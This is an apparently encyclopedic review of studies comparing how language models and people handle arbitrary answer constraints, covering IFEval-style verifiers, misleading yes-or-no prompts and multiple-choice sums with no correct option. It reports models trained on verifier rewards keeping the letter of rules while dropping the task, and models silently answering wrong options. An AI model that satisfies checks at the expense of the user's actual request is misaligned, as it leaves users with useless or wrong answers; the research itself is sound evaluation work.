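# How language models and people answer under arbitrary constraints

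## Arbitrary constraints and how people and models are compared

An arbitrary constraint is a rule on the form or content of an answer that the task does not require. For example, a user might ask a chat model (a language model trained to answer people, such as ChatGPT or Claude) why the sky is blue and require the answer to be one word long or contain no commas. Teachers, quiz hosts and survey designers set similar rules for people. Researchers use such rules to test what a person or a model gives up when the wording of a request conflicts with its purpose.

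A constraint is arbitrary if the user could delete it and still be asking for the same thing, so whether a rule is arbitrary depends on the task. A limit of 280 characters is arbitrary for an answer to a history question, but necessary for a post on a site that cuts off anything longer. *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes a wider view of constraints and treats every prompt as a combination of them. For example, a request for a short, funny joke about research fixes the type of text, its length, its style and its subject.

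### Kinds of constraint

Some rules restrict the set of answers, such as yes or no, A or B, or one of four options. A prompt with such a rule is a forced choice, and it may leave out the answer the respondent would otherwise have given. Other rules set a length, such as one word or exactly 50 words. Still others ban or require particular words, letters or punctuation marks.

A misplaced instruction belongs to a different task or to none. An example is a remark about cooking placed between a paragraph and the question about it. The reader has to decide whether to follow the instruction or ignore it.

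Finally, rules can conflict with each other or with the task. "Answer in French and use no French words" is a contradiction. Banning the letter e in an answer about the color blue is a milder conflict. The word "blue" breaks the rule, but a patient writer can answer without using it.

### One request, six outcomes

For example, the request "Explain why the sky is blue without the letter e" rules out the usual explanation, because "the", "blue", "scatter", "wavelength" and "molecule" all contain an e. The table gives an invented answer for each of six outcomes.

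| Outcome | Meaning | Specimen answer | Contains an e? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Keeps the rule and does the task | "Sunlight is a mix of many colors. Gas in air knocks cobalt light about in all ways, but ruddy light mostly runs straight through. So, looking up, you catch cobalt from all parts of your sky." | No |
| Silent partial compliance | Keeps some constraints, breaks others, and does not tell the user | "Sunlight has many colors, and air scatters blue light most, so blue is what you find all across the sky." | Yes, in four words |
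| Flagging | Tells the user that a constraint is faulty, impossible or in conflict with another | "The word 'blue' has an e in it, so I can't even name the color under this rule. May I write 'cobalt' instead, or would you rather drop the rule?" | Yes |
| Refusal | Openly declines the task | "Sorry, I can't do that." | No |
| Evasion | Avoids the task without openly declining it | "Sky color is a topic that has drawn many curious minds, and it is worth looking into." | No |
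| Over-compliance | Keeps the letter of the rule at the expense of what the request was for | "Sun. Air. Gas. Cobalt." | No |

These categories are not sharply separated. With a single rule, "partial" can only mean that most words in the answer follow the rule and a few break it. Flagging can be combined with any of the other responses, as when a model points out the problem with "blue" and then complies anyway. Even in the compliant example, following the rule makes the answer fit the question less well, since a child who asked about blue gets an answer about cobalt.

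### Verifiers, judges and IFEval

A verifier is a short program that checks whether a text follows a given rule. For the sky question, one line of code that searches for the letter e is enough. This program passes four of the six answers in the table: the good explanation, the refusal, the evasion and the string of four nouns. It fails the flagging answer, which many users would rank second. A pass rate alone therefore does not show whether an answer is still useful.

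Scoring models this way goes back largely to IFEval, a test set that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) at Google introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They chose 25 types of instruction that a program can check, including "no commas", forbidden words, letter counts, word counts and a choice from fixed options, and used them in 541 prompts. One prompt requires an answer of fewer than 487 words to the question of who built the first artificial ice rink. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 77% of the prompts, and the smaller PaLM 2 S did so in 43%. The team did not test people on the prompts.

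Even simple checks go wrong in edge cases. If the rule is to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, a simple program finds asterisks and reports a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which strips formatting and also checks the answer without its first or last line. This lets an answer pass if it opens with a line like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that breaks a word limit.

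Models have since come close to the maximum score on the test. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.8% for the largest reasoning model in an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. Scores drop on less familiar rules. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a set of 58 new constraint types, on which the same Olmo model scores 68.1%. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads up to three such rules over a conversation. The best of the 14 models tested, which did not include the newest releases, followed all the rules in 48.4% of tasks.

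Programs cannot check some things, such as whether an explanation explains anything. That takes a human grader, who is slow and expensive, or an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares other models' answers. Xu and colleagues graded identical answers with three LLM judges and found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. In the data of *IF-RewardBench* (2026), human annotators scored 0.74 out of 1 at spotting broken constraints and the model Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.68, while both scored above 0.9 at recognizing constraints that were kept. So if a judge reports no broken constraints, that is only weak evidence that there were none, and a program is better for checking rules about commas or letters.

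### Why training might reward keeping the rule

A chat model begins as a base model, which developers train only to continue text. This training doesn't make the model answer questions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) cites the researcher Andrew Lampinen's point that a blank line for someone to fill in, or a joke about the question, is a perfectly good continuation of a test question.

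*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied instruction tuning to the base model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the imitating model on new prompts to give answers that the reward model scored highly. When the contractors evaluated the results, they recorded whether each answer satisfied the constraint in the instruction. The tuned models did so more often than GPT-3, for instance when a prompt asked for two paragraphs or less.

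That could be a side effect of pleasing the raters, but more recent training rewards rule-keeping directly. Ettinger and colleagues describe a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns from a score. About 30,000 of the 105,000 prompts for their reasoning model include one to five constraints. For these prompts, verifiers score an answer 1 if it keeps every constraint and 0 otherwise. Results for their smaller model suggest that much of the rule-keeping comes from this stage. Its IFEval score was 77.9 after imitation, 75.9 after preference training on stronger and weaker model answers, and 88.2 after reinforcement learning.

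Under this scheme, an answer that follows four rules and explains that the fifth is impossible scores 0, the same as an answer that breaks the fifth rule without saying so. The model also gets little practice with rules that deserve an objection. The constraint prompts come from Pyatkin and colleagues, who kept a list of contradictory constraints to avoid combining them, and Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Chat models may therefore be better at obeying rules than at questioning them, but this is a guess based on the design of the training. Neither team trained the same model with and without impossible requests to compare the results.

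The evidence for over-compliance is more direct. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model with verifier rewards and gave it an arithmetic problem about a flower shop, along with unrelated demands for at least 972 words, five uses of the word "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never gave a price or a profit. This case was extreme, but average scores show the same pattern. With this training, a model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, while its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge rates answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

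To fix this, the team added a bonus to the reward when a reward model also scored the answer highly. This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6 but lowered IFBench to 30, which erased most of the gain on unfamiliar rules. The team calls the mixture a good balance, though even on IFEval the model kept a little under half of its gain, scoring 86.1.

Many current chat models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Under a letter ban, a model can use these steps to draft an answer, find any banned letters and try again. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 27B succeeded on 22.3% of tasks with the mode off and 37.6% with it on. Graders normally discard the intermediate steps, as Ettinger and colleagues did, so a banned letter in the draft doesn't count as a violation.

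### A checklist for comparing people with models

Test sets for models often lack a human score, and when they have one, the conditions under which people took the test are often unclear. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. Six points matter most when comparing people and models under arbitrary constraints. Webson and colleagues, who gave the same yes-or-no items to crowdworkers and models, discuss several of these points in an appendix on fair comparison, and their own design shows how hard the rest are to satisfy.

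- Same wording. The items were identical, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also received a standing instruction that they must strictly answer only "Yes" or "No", where people simply saw two buttons. In a study of constraints, an extra line like that is one more constraint.

- Same chance to object. Buttons leave no room for "this question makes no sense". For two of the models the researchers only compared how probable "Yes" and "No" were as the next word, which leaves no room either. That is even-handed, but it hides flagging on both sides. A comparison in which the model may write freely and the person may only click is worse, since any difference in objections could come from the form.

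- Memory between questions. A model can meet every prompt afresh, while a person remembers the last one and starts to guess what the experimenter is after. Each participant therefore answered one test question, with the competence checks placed after it. Webson and colleagues concede that this is a somewhat contrived situation, since most psychology experiments allow practice trials, and they think examples before the test are likely the more productive way to probe what a model can do.

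- Attention and pay. Participants got $0.50, plus $0.10 for each correct answer and the prospect of a better-paid study if they did well. A bonus keeps people awake, but it also gives them a reason to work out which answer the researcher will count as correct. Of 597 responses, the researchers dropped 93 from people who had rushed through all five questions in under 33 seconds. With the rushed responses left in, scores in every condition drifted toward 50%, which is what coin-flipping would give.

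- Sample size. The 504 remaining people were spread over 194 different items, or between two and three per item. That is enough to compare whole categories of instruction and far too few to say how people treat one particular sentence. More runs are no cure on the model's side: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran at a setting that always picks the most probable next word, so a repeat should add next to nothing.

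- Human behavior measured or assumed. It is tempting to skip the participants and write down what any sensible person would do. Webson had done this in an earlier paper with Ellie Pavlick, which took it for granted that irrelevant instructions would throw people off; when the larger team asked actual people, most of them ignored such instructions and got on with the task.

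## Yes-or-no questions with irrelevant or misleading instructions

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave language models instructions that did not explain the task. They were testing whether instructions help models the way they help people, by explaining what to do, as many researchers had assumed.

The researchers used an inference task, in which the model gets a passage and a sentence and has to decide whether the sentence follows from the passage. Between the two, they put one of more than 30 templates. Some templates contained the right question, some a question about something else, such as grammar or sports, and some only an irrelevant remark about soup stock or Middle English. A few added no text.

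Most models of the time could barely do the task from an instruction alone, so the researchers gave them between 4 and 256 solved examples and measured how quickly they improved. Models learned as fast with the soup remark as with a proper instruction, even GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Misleading questions slowed learning in some models, but not in a consistent pattern. Models learned most slowly with the empty gap.

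T0++, a heavily instruction-tuned model, could do the task with no examples. It scored 78% both when asked "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence and when asked whether the sentence was grammatically correct. Every sentence in the set was grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have said yes each time and scored 52.7%.

The answer words mattered much more. With 32 examples, one small model's median score differed by 22 points depending on whether "yes" meant "follows" or "does not follow". Models often learned faster from an irrelevant remark with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports a similar weakness in later models, whose scores on multiple-choice exams fell when only the style of the option labels changed.

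### The assumptions about people

Webson and Pavlick concluded that models probably do not understand instructions the way people do. That conclusion depends on their claim that people should do better with a proper instruction than with a misleading one, an irrelevant one, or none. They did not test the templates on people, but wrote that it was hard to imagine a person scoring 72%, as T0++ had, when the only "instruction" was a complaint about inflections in Middle English.

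They considered whether a model might understand an irrelevant prompt but ignore it. They argued that a model that ignored its prompts would score the same with all of them, and these models' scores varied. But this only shows that the models didn't ignore every prompt. A reader can ignore a pointless remark and still follow a real instruction, which is roughly what people did.

### The same items for people and models

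In 2023 Webson and colleagues gave lightly edited versions of 22 of the prompts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They combined each prompt with 12 passage-sentence pairs, or 5 if the prompt was misleading.

| Prompt type | Example of the text between passage and sentence | Prompts | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" | 5 | 60 |
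| Misleading | "Is the above paragraph a piece of sports news?" | 10 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | 5 | 60 |
| Null | No text | 2 | 24 |

T0++ and Flan-T5, both with 11 billion parameters, received the same items, as did OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Unlike T0++, Flan-T5 was trained on inference tasks.

The team chose every misleading item so that following the instruction and doing the inference task would give different answers. Otherwise, a click would not show which task the person had done. In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The second sentence is "A female rabbit is called a buck", and the question is whether the passage and the sentence have lots of similar words. They do, so a person who follows the instruction clicks Yes, while a person who does the inference task clicks No because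 the passage contradicts the sentence. The team scored all answers against the inference task, so a low score on these items means that the respondent followed the instruction.

People mostly followed the instructions. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference whatever the instruction was. This is silent partial compliance, since the models answered yes or no but didn't do the task they were given.

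GPT-4 was closer to people, but its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt. When the question was whether the passage had the same meaning as the sentence, people scored 0 on inference, which is perfect obedience. GPT-4 and T0++ scored 1, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6. These scores come from only five items, and on all five the obedient answer was No and the inference answer was Yes. A model that tended to answer Yes would therefore appear to be doing inference. On the word-overlap items, where the answers were reversed, the same model would appear to be obeying. A tendency to answer Yes could explain some of GPT-4's variation.

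People and models behaved similarly on irrelevant prompts. On the prompt about Middle English, people scored 0.79, T0++ and Flan-T5 0.83, GPT-4 0.75 and GPT-3.5 0.67. People thus beat the 72% that had seemed hard to imagine, though the comparison is a little unfair because the 2023 items were hand-picked to be easy. The differences between respondents are small. Each prompt had 12 items, so GPT-4 got one fewer right than T0++. People's scores varied less across the irrelevant prompts than the models' did.

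In the published version, Webson and colleagues no longer count success with irrelevant prompts as evidence against understanding, but they still regard the failure to follow misleading instructions as a concern.

### Inference as a default task

Webson and colleagues suggest that people treat inference as a default task, which they do when the instructions give them no useful guidance. They concede that inference may be a more natural default than a task like judging whether a review is positive. They think this strengthens the result, because people followed the misleading instructions despite their tendency to default to inference.

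That argument works for misleading instructions. For irrelevant ones, a strong default is a problem because it may fully explain why people did so well. The layout of the items probably helped too. After the remark about zoning, the second sentence appeared in quotation marks with a question mark, above Yes and No buttons. Someone who skips the remark sees a passage about Milan followed by "La Scala opera house is located in Milan, Italy"?, which is already close to a proper question. The null prompts had no such punctuation, and people did worse on them. Webson and Pavlick had found that punctuation made a large difference to models under irrelevant prompts, while proper instructions seemed to suppress the effect. The human study had no irrelevant prompt without a question mark, so it can't separate the effect of the layout from people's own sense of what to do.

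People didn't always follow misleading instructions either. After the test item, each worker answered four check items, two with proper instructions and two with misleading ones. Of the 504 workers, 384 got both proper items right, but only 238 followed both misleading instructions. Because the instructed task and the inference task again had opposite answers, the other 266 gave the inference answer at least once. Some of these answers were surely slips, but the average seems to combine people who read instructions strictly with people who tend to fall back on inference. The 238 strict readers followed the misleading instructions on the test items much more often than the full group did.

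A small pilot with undergraduates suggests how the drift happens. Each student answered 32 items under a single instruction, and some learned after each item whether their answer was right for the inference task. One student without this feedback had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Nearly all of them were, so the student began to wonder what the question was for and decided that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement based on the text", which amounts to doing the inference task. A person who reasons this way gives the same answers as a model that appears to have ignored the instruction.

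Another student, who did get feedback on the grammar question, worked out the real task and wrote that "the question should be changed". A third, whose instruction was irrelevant, was confused that the same remark kept appearing. These examples of flagging were recorded only because the students, unlike the Mechanical Turk workers, could write comments at the end. The pilot had only eight students in the feedback condition, so it shows what people can do but is weak evidence of how often they do it.

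Experience may also affect the default. In another pilot, 29 workers who had never taken part in language research seemed to follow the literal instruction more closely than a general group of 67, though the team called this inconclusive. If the difference is real, some workers may have learned from earlier paid studies what researchers usually want, much as a model picks up a habit in training.

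Excluding rushed workers matters less, since the prompt types stayed in the same order when the team added those workers back. The small number of people per item is a bigger limitation. If workers were spread evenly, the score of 0.79 comes from about 31 people and the score of 0 from about 13. Those numbers are enough to distinguish people from T0++ on the same-meaning question, but not enough to rank people against Flan-T5 on the Middle English one.

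### Newer models and the pull of the usual task

The models in the 2023 study are long out of date. Several newer tests make the same conflict more explicit by telling the model not to give the usual answer. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models of five sizes on three such instructions: pick a wrong option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

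A model might avoid the usual answer simply because it can't find it. To rule that out, the researchers counted only the items that a model got right under a normal instruction:

failure rate = (items with the usual answer under both instructions) ÷ (items with the usual answer under the normal instruction)

A rate of 100% means the model never adjusted its answer. The table gives the rate for one set of questions per task, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

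| Parameters | Reading questions, wrong option requested | Film reviews, opposite sentiment requested | Arithmetic, double requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 9% | 18% |

The smallest models did the usual task almost regardless of the instruction, much as T0++ had, and the largest mostly obeyed. The middle sizes depended heavily on wording, and the 50% for film reviews is an average of three wordings with very different results. The arithmetic column fits this pattern less closely, and its first figure is based on only about 16 problems because the smallest model could solve so few. Farajidizaji and Raina tested one family of models with reasoning mode off, and they did not test people. Their instructions are also easier to notice than the one in the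 rabbit item, because "Answer incorrectly" contradicts the usual task, while a question about similar words only replaces it.

Reasoning mode seems to help with open contradictions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects instructions that run against habits from training, including requests for deliberately wrong answers. The reasoning release of the largest Qwen3 model scored 58% on the English versions of these requests, while the ordinary release scored 22%. Among OpenAI's models, o3-mini, which also reasons first, scored 94%, and GPT-4.1 scored 31%. Newer systems may do better. In *MultiVerse* (2026), which adds instructions about behavior to tasks for AI agents, GPT-6 Astra broke 1.1% of the instructions about when to ask for clarification or go ahead without it.

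But reasoning can also lead a model to solve the familiar version of a task instead of the one it was given. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". The number of rabbits therefore never changes, and a model without reasoning got this right. A reasoning model rejected the condition as too trivial, read it as "temporarily infertile" and solved the original puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of error in a test of 11 models. Some were almost perfect on well-known puzzles, but scores dropped sharply when small changes made the puzzles trivial. Prompts that encouraged step-by-step thinking reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. One possible explanation is that an odd word in a famous puzzle is easier to mistake for a typo than a direct order to answer wrongly.

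Chat models' most general default may be to answer any question in their input. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, asked six models to rewrite, proofread or translate texts that contained questions or tasks. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, translated math problems properly 92% of the time. When the text was a story summary with a question at the end, it succeeded 9% of the time at translating and never at rewriting. Models typically answer the question instead. A human translator would presumably translate it, but Hwang and colleagues did not test any, and the 2021 argument went wrong by relying on this kind of untested assumption.

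Irrelevant material can do more harm than the zoning remark did. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school math problems in Bangla, adding two irrelevant facts to a problem lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. An extra fact in a math problem is probably easier to mistake for a relevant one than a remark about zoning in a question about an opera house, and the models often used the extra facts in their calculations.

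Recent comparisons with people are less direct than the 2023 one. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which a person names the color of a word and ignores its meaning. When the color and meaning conflicted, the average accuracy of 54 open-weight models fell from 93% to 56%, while in existing human data it fell from 98% to 93%. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the drop was only about 4 percentage points larger than people's, and a difference of zero was within the margin of error. However, the people had seen colored words under time pressure, while the models read text labels with no time limit.

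Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, gave people and models almost the same instructions in a block-building game. Some instructions left out a color or a number, such as a request to stack three blue blocks and then put two blocks beside them. People assume without being told that the two blocks should also be blue. With a speaker who reliably meant this default, GPT-5.1 followed it 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%. A second speaker sometimes left out the color when a different one was intended, and both people and models became less confident with that speaker.

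In another version of the game, the models could give up a few points to ask a question before building. Their lower confidence did not lead them to ask sensibly. Some asked too often regardless of the speaker, and others guessed when they should have asked. The human data come only from the version without questions, so Bila and colleagues could not check whether people would have timed their questions better.

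## Multiple-choice questions where every permitted answer is wrong

In the yes-or-no experiments, one of the two answers always suited the instruction, but a forced choice can also leave out the right answer. Suppose a quiz question is 59 + 63, the options are 117 and 123, and the only permitted replies are "A" and "B". Respondents can give the correct answer, 122, only by breaking the rule.

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on questions like this in August 2024, and also tested 50 people. The models are old, but the prompts varied in enough ways to give some idea of why a model picks a wrong option.

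### The reflective judgment score

The main test used addition problems with numbers of one, two or three digits. Every prompt contained the rule "Respond solely with A or B" and two options. In the control version, one option was right. In the other versions both were wrong, though close to the right sum, and the prompt came in three forms:

- Easy: "The answer may not be in the options."
- Standard: no further sentence.
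- Hard: "You must choose exactly one option."

The team borrowed the term "reflective judgment" from research on how adolescents and adults learn to reason. For a model, it means the ability to override an instruction that would lead to an error. The score is a simple fraction:

reflective judgment score = (answers that reject both options or give the right sum) ÷ (all answers)

A model gets credit if it flags the problem or writes "122" without comment. If it picks a letter, it over-complies, because it follows the rule but gives the user a wrong sum. The table shows the scores of five models, with their accuracy on the control version in the last column.

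| Model | Easy | Standard | Hard | Accuracy with a right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| o1-mini | 39% | 41.8% | 18.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |

The last column shows that the addition was not the difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected almost every time when the prompt mentioned that the answer might be missing, and almost never without that hint. So it could tell that both options were wrong, at least when prompted to check. GPT-4o answered with one of the letters even with the hint. The easy condition kept the "solely" rule, so a model that obeyed it could not act on the hint.

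A weakness of the score is that it cannot distinguish a model that missed the problem from one that noticed it and obeyed anyway, just as a teacher can't tell why a student circled B. A score of 0% is evidence that a model follows rules strictly. Whether it is also evidence of poor judgment depends on what the user wanted from the rule. For example, answering "122" would help a child doing homework but would cause an error in a program that accepts only one letter.

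Llama 3.1 405B objected more than twice as often when told that it must choose an option (the hard condition) as when given no such instruction (the standard condition). In *When All Options Are Wrong*, a 2024 workshop version of the study, Góral and Wiśnios also found that it objected more in the hard condition (89%) than in the standard one (55%). A few other models also objected more in the hard condition, though from lower starting points. Perhaps the added instruction draws attention to the options, but neither version of the study tests this.

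The decimals suggest more precision than the numbers have. GPT-4o's 0.9% fits one answer in 110, which would be the 55 single-digit sums with the options in both orders. Llama's 42.5% can't be a fraction of 110, but it can be 85 out of 200, and another table in the paper gives the same figure for the two-digit sums. The main results therefore seem to use different difficulty levels for different models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score in the standard condition also changed from 14% in the workshop version to 64.5% in the later one. GPT-4o mini has 58% in the main results, but in a separate count only 162 of its 1,530 answers, or 11%, were reflective. Differences as large as Claude's 99% against 0.1% are safe to interpret, but the results are too unreliable to rank the models in the middle.

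The team found a similar pattern when it swapped the sums for 400 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were no more likely to object when the questions were medical, where a wrong answer could matter more.

In a smaller test of 50 questions, both options were unsafe or plainly bad advice, such as mixing bleach with ammonia or leaving the open container indoors. GPT-4o rejected both options in 88% of the standard prompts and 68% of the hard ones, although it had never rejected two wrong sums in either condition. It broke the instruction "Respond solely with A or B" to avoid recommending something harmful, but not to avoid a false sum. Safety training is the obvious explanation, since it gives a model practice in turning down requests and ordinary arithmetic does not.

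### Training, size and wording

To see what training adds, Góral and colleagues compared base models with later versions of the same models. These are the scores in the standard condition:

| Model family | Base model | After instruction tuning only | After further training on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 99% | not tested | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.9% | not tested | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80% | not tested | 39% |
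| DeepSeekMath 7B | 92% | 12% | 100% |

The team concludes that training for helpfulness can make a model less ready to question a flawed task. The Qwen figures fit this, but the base models may owe part of their score to ignoring the instruction on how to answer. In one example, Qwen2-Math worked out that 59 + 63 is 122 and noted that no option matched. It then wrote new quiz questions of its own, starting with 100 − 27, as a base model does when it continues a page of exercises. A model that pays little attention to the word "solely" in the instruction will often write the sum, and the score counts this as reflection. The control version does not rule this out, because the scoring program accepted the number as well as the letter. Tuning may therefore lower the score partly by making models follow the rule, without changing their ability to see that the options are wrong.

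DeepSeekMath is the exception. Instruction tuning cut its score from 92% to 12%, as expected, but a further stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 100% in all three conditions. According to Góral and colleagues, that stage used step-by-step math problems with labels taken automatically from benchmarks. Rewarding correct results could teach a model to write 122 regardless of the answer rule, whereas rewarding it for following rules would make that less likely. Nobody has isolated this cause, but the exception shows that the drop can be avoided when training a chat model.

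Larger models generally did better. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the one with 8 billion parameters never objected, while the 70-billion and 405-billion versions objected to 50% and 91.5% of the hard prompts. In the standard condition, however, the 70-billion version objected more often than the 405-billion one, at 60% compared with 42.5%. Size also doesn't explain why a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath did better than all of them.

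Small changes in wording affected scores about as much as model size did. The team tried six versions of the rule on two-digit sums, including "Pick A or B as the only answer" and "Select either A or B, nothing else". Llama 3.1 405B averaged 80% across the six, almost double its score with the original wording, while Claude 3 Haiku stayed below 1%.

The team then replaced the numbers with random nouns, so that a sum might have "elephant" and "rocket" as its options. If models pick a wrong number because it looks roughly right, they should not pick a noun. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math objected every time. When the options were wrong numbers, about 53% of choices went to the one closer to the right sum, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The weaker models therefore seem to have picked an option because the rule required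 it, and what the options contained made little difference.

The team reports that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved scores by more than 85%. Some of that gain may come from the setup. The team told the model to think first "and then respond solely with A or B", which let it mention that 122 was missing. They also capped answers at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The printed answers from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B both break off after noting that 122 is not an option and before choosing a letter. If the cap cut them off, the team may have scored unfinished answers as objections. Claude 3 Haiku did finish, calculating 122 correctly and then concluding, "Therefore, the answer is B. 123".

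The clearest evidence about the rule "Respond solely with A or B" comes from a test in which the team deleted it and kept everything else. They did this for one model, whose scores match no row in the main results.

| Condition | Score with the rule | Score without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 39.1% |
| Standard | 9.1% | 83.6% |
| Hard | 0% | 95.5% |

In the standard condition, removing the six words that limited what the reply could contain eliminated most of the wrong answers, so the model had been able to do the sum and report it all along. The hard condition is more surprising, because the prompt still told the model to choose exactly one option and the model almost always declined. The limit on the reply therefore suppressed objections far more than the order to choose did. It is harder to explain why the gain was smallest when the prompt hinted that the answer might be missing.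 These results come from a single model, but scores also rose when the team dropped the instruction for four named models.

### Fifty people and three trick sums

For the human study, Góral and colleagues recruited 50 people aged 17 to 37 through social media. Each person did 30 sums, three of which, one per difficulty level, had no right option. The team included only three because people remember earlier questions and might spot a pattern. Participants typed their answers in a free-text field. Asked for 6 + 8 with the options 15 and 16, some wrote "B", and others wrote "it's 14", "None" or just a question mark.

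People got 26.5 of the 27 ordinary sums right on average. For the trick sums, the paper reports that participants identified 2.02 out of 3 on average, that 14 people identified none, and that 15 missed only one. These figures can't all be correct. If 14 people found none and 15 found two, the other 21 could have found at most three each:

(14 × 0 + 15 × 2 + 21 × 3) ÷ 50 = 93 ÷ 50 = 1.86

People objected to 67% of the trick sums if the mean of 2.02 is right, or between 45% and 62% if the counts are right. The lower limit assumes that, apart from the eight people with perfect scores on the whole quiz, the remaining 13 found only one trick sum each. Overall, people seem to have objected to between 45% and 67% of the trick sums.

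The paper also states that over 80% of participants struggled with the invalid options. Judging by the numbers, this probably counts the 42 of 50 people (84%) who did not get a perfect score on the whole quiz. If so, it could include people who caught all three trick sums but got an ordinary one wrong. Based on the counts alone, at least 29 people (58%) missed a trick sum.

The team found that models did worse than people on average. But people were told to "Choose either A or B", while models were told to "Respond solely with A or B". Góral and Wiśnios add that the instructions also asked people to choose only from the options provided. That rule is weaker than a ban on writing anything else, and an empty text field suggests that other answers are welcome. Deleting the "solely" rule changed one model's result by 75 percentage points, so the difference in wording could account for the whole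 gap between people and models, or hide a gap in the other direction.

People's memory of earlier sums also matters, because a long run in which the right answer was always there could have made them less watchful. But anyone who caught one trick sum had a reason to look for more. With only three trick sums per person, the study can't separate these effects from a general tendency to follow instructions or from haste.

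The study does show that people also choose wrong options for sums they can do, even when they have space to object. If the counts are right, they also suggest that people differ a lot, since 14 never objected and at least eight always did. The study does not support a ranking of people against GPT-4o or any other model, which would require testing people and models with exactly the same wording.

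### Do models learn this from annotators?

Góral and colleagues suggest that training may explain the similarity. If the people who compare model answers for training tend to pick one even when both are bad, models could learn the habit from the data.

To look for signs of this, the team examined HH-RLHF, a public collection of such comparisons from Anthropic. They used GPT-4o to find the math questions, then checked the original annotators' preferred answers in a random sample of 50. More than 40% were wrong. One question was to solve 23z + 3 = 10, where z is about 0.3. The annotator preferred an answer of 0.7 to one of 2.6. Both were wrong, so the annotator was in much the same position as a model choosing between 117 and 123.

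Other errors in the sample occurred even though a correct answer was available. For the square root of 9, an annotator preferred "3.16" to "3". The 40% figure does not distinguish these errors from cases where both answers were wrong, so it shows that the data contain many errors, but not that annotators put rules before accuracy.

The team also cites Llama 3.1, whose developer, Meta, let annotators write their own answer when they were unhappy with the ones on offer. The largest Llama 3.1 model was among the best at rejecting wrong options, but the smallest scored 0% in every condition. DeepSeekMath also fits the theory poorly, because it lost most of its ability to object during instruction tuning, before any feedback stage. The decisive experiment would train one model on preference data with the errors left in and another on a corrected copy. Góral and colleagues did not run it, and they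 present the link as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is still reasonable, but models could learn the same behavior by imitating compliant answers or being rewarded directly for following rules, without any bias among annotators.

### Adding "none of the above"

One remedy is to add "None of the above" to the options, so that a model can follow the rule and still be right. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on three versions of MMLU questions: the original, one with "None of the above" in place of the right answer, and one with it in place of a wrong answer.

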